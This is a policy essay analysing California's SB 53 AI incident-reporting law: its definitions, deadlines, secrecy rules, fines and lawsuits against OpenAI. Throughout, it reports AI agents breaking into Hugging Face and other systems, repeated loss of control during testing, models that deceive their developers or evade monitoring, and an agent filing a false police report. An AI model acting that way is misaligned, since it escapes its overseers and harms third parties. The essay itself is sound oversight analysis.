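Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should report incidents before anyone is hurt. They consider the present rule circular because a company must know whether its model deceived it and whether the risk has increased before it has a duty to report, yet the purpose of reporting is to find out such things. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced biological or hacking abilities, or expose failures of safety and security. Because a report takes little work, they think the reporting requirement can cover many kinds of events, with more burdensome disclosures required only for the most serious.

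Snow testified that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in its agents in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. A duty to report near misses might have alerted the state before Hugging Face was breached, although the Act gives Cal OES no power to halt a test.

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a good reason not to require a report every time an employee clicks on a malicious link, but a weaker reason to leave out attacks carried out by the company's own models, which Snow himself had distinguished from ordinary cyber threats because no human directed them. A better objection to the Institute's proposal is that a word like "unexpected" gives companies little guidance. Arnold and Llerena would have a regulator fill in the details, but SB 53 gives no agency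 the power to revise the definition of an incident.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, publicly proposed on 21 August that California extend the Act to frontier models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The proposal defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

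That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover a model that deceives its developer without touching an outside system, or a theft of weights by human hackers. The emphasis on training and evaluation also captures only part of the problem, because the main obstacle in July was the definition of an incident. There is a gap early in training, since a model may not count as a frontier model until its training passes 10^26 operations. But the Act already covers incidents during internal use, and the reporting form must include a question about such use.

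Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, objected in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the cost of monitoring could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. His objection is weaker against a duty to report, which costs far less than continuous monitoring, and the Act's compute threshold already exempts most small companies.

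The governor's office responded to the criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review does not have to consider the definition of an incident. OpenAI made its request in the final days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether an amendment could pass in time. The next opportunity is the legislation promised for January, since the governor's November recommendations include wider incident reporting.

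Arnold and Llerena report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does. In New York, according to a City & State New York report cited by the Public Press, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with language taken almost verbatim from SB 53. The bill's sponsors kept some stronger provisions on accountability and liability. Because the three states share the definition, an event like the Hugging Face break-in raises the same doubts in each of them. If California alone amends its definition, the old wording will remain in force in the other two.

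## Reporting to the state and penalties

Under section 22757.13, a frontier developer must tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If a model injures someone on 1 March and its developer finds out on 20 March, the report is due by 4 April.

### From discovery to report

The Act does not specify whether a developer "discovers" an incident when it learns of the event or when it concludes that the event meets the definition. The difference could have mattered after the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI publicly connected to its agents on 21 July 2026. If the break-in qualified as an incident, the deadline under the first reading was no later than 5 August. Under the second, the 15-day reporting period might not have begun by 10 August, when OpenAI told the Assembly hearing that it was still investigating.

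The first reading is probably better, because the Act lets a developer amend its report as it learns more. A first report can therefore be incomplete. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with the Act, OpenAI investigates a possible incident and then analyses whether the law requires a report. It promises to meet the legal deadlines, but a long investigation could use up the 15 days before OpenAI decides whether it must report.

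Cal OES's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The statute does not require the form to identify the model involved or describe what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. The statute also has no separate category for uncertain cases, so a company that is unsure whether an event qualifies has to either argue that its own model caused a critical safety incident or not report the event.

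If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. The Act does not clearly excuse the developer from also reporting to Cal OES within 15 days, so a careful company would do both.

The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer learns that thieves have copied its model's weights and plan to use them to attack a hospital tomorrow. The theft is not yet a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt, so the Act does not require the developer to warn anyone.

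Members of the public can also report incidents, using the same secure portal as developers, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The page does not show how many reports have come in. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. This means the office does not have to investigate every complaint about a chatbot, but a victim may know about an attack before the developer does. According to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

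### Who sees the reports

Cal OES or the Attorney General may forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The Act does not require them to forward reports or to notify the people affected by an incident.

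Journalists and other members of the public cannot use the California Public Records Act to demand the reports. The California Legislature justified this exemption by finding that disclosure could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched security flaw. It is a weaker reason to withhold a report years after the developer has fixed the problem, but the exemption has no time limit. The exemption does not stop a developer from publishing its own account.

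From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report could show, for example, that three incidents occurred in a year, two involving deception and one involving loss of control, but it will not name the companies. So few companies train frontier models that even a brief description of an incident might identify the company involved, which gives Cal OES a reason to keep the report vague.

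A low count in the yearly report would be weak evidence that the models are safe, because the report will leave out events that companies decided they did not have to report and tips from the public that nobody reviewed. *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, likewise says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state must decide early on how to sort it. The Attorney General must also publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, which might reveal problems that companies did not report.

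### Summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if nothing has gone wrong. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. A summary might describe the risk that a model writing a company's code could get around the company's monitoring.

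The summaries are more secret than the incident reports. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are also exempt from public records requests. The yearly report covers only incidents, and the clause on forwarding documents to the Legislature and other agencies does not include the summaries. Legislators deciding whether to regulate internal use therefore have no guaranteed way to learn what companies have told the state about it.

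### Using a federal standard instead

A developer could follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's if Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document for that purpose. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The developer would then declare to Cal OES that it intends to comply by following the federal standard.

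The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could lose its direct source of information about incidents. But a developer that chooses to comply through the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the California Act. This could make even voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opt in. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the standard no longer meets the conditions.

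The substitution applies to section 22757.13, which covers incident reports. A developer would still have to send the state summaries of internal risk, because that duty is in section 22757.12. Congress has not yet provided an obvious candidate for designation. A comprehensive AI bill was still pending there in November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

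### The fines

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer can incur it in four ways:

- failing to publish or send a document the Act requires, or producing one that does not comply
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance
- failing to report an incident as required
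- failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework

Smaller frontier developers do not face this penalty. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so Cal OES cannot fine a company for a late report, and the victim of an incident cannot sue to collect the penalty. A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, but the Act has no such defence for a company that breaks its framework.

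Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the fines could depend on how long a violation lasts. The enacted text ties the amount only to severity and has no daily fine. A court might treat a long delay as more severe, but the maximum for that violation would still be $1 million.

The Act also does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a company promises to rate each new model for four kinds of risk and then releases three models with no ratings. That could count as three violations, one per model, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or as twelve, one per missing rating, with a maximum of $12 million. Allegations against OpenAI raise nearly the same question.

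### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking the Act in February 2026, over the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

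OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the Act. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

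Ambiguity in a promise should not automatically excuse the company that wrote it. OpenAI could have clarified the wording before releasing the model, as the Midas Project pointed out. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework the Act requires. The document covers four risks: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each risk except harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published tiers for any of its three major releases since the framework's publication, which *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists as the preview of GPT-5.6,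 GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra that framework's highest cybersecurity rating. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

That answer is plausible for cybersecurity, because the Act requires companies to publish summaries of their assessments and results but not to express the results as tiers. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. If OpenAI assessed that risk under the newer framework, the Act required it to publish a summary of the results. If OpenAI did not assess it, the company has to explain why its framework allowed that.

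The framework's wording may help OpenAI, because it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But it also commits the company to reviewing the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. The allegation is therefore serious but not proven, and it depends on the models being above the Act's compute threshold. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, stressed that the Act requires little, since companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them.

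### California's suit against OpenAI

The state's first major case over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, two months after his office said it was investigating the attack. In his office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

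The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a claim under it can rest on the violation of another statute, so SB 53 could still support the claim under that law. The complaint opens by alleging that OpenAI broke its internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards, conduct that resembles two violations of SB 53.

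Bonta can win under the older laws without proving that the break-in was a critical safety incident. SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a company cannot defend itself simply by showing that it had nothing to report to Cal OES.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If nobody was hurt and no other clause applied, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of these incidents. The state learned the figure through its dealings with OpenAI over the attack. A broader reporting duty might have revealed the pattern earlier.

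The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports these as claims that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation.

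OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Other companies' models have broken into outside systems, but that does not address the allegation that OpenAI withheld information.

Four nonprofits also used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX the same month, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The nonprofits cannot collect SB 53's civil penalty, but they can ask a court to order the companies to change their conduct. The complaint's examples include an AI agent that gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

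### Does the fine deter?

The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the revenue a company must exceed to count as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter a company such as Anthropic, whose annual revenue was then reportedly approaching $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

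Even a small fine may be enough to make companies file reports, because filling in a short form costs almost nothing and a company that hides an incident risks exposure by a whistleblower or a lawsuit. Following a safety framework can cost much more, because it may mean delaying a model. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a delay that reduced sales by 1 per cent for one week would cost about $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum fine for one violation.

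The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can be penalised for breaking their frameworks, but they choose most of the commitments in them. Gallagher's example is Anthropic, which published a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53 and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law's scope. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, sees the lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define best practices. This is a fair argument against detailed technical rules, but it does not justify such a low penalty for companies that break their own rules.

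New York chose a shorter deadline than California and higher fines for repeat violations. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum would matter most in a case like the Midas Project's, which alleges that OpenAI made the same omission in successive releases. But $3 million is a small sum for these companies, and the 72 hours begin only once the developer has determined that an incident occurred.

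The likelihood of enforcement may matter more than the maximum penalty. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. These staff could check whether a company's tests match its published framework, which outsiders like the Midas Project cannot do from public documents alone.
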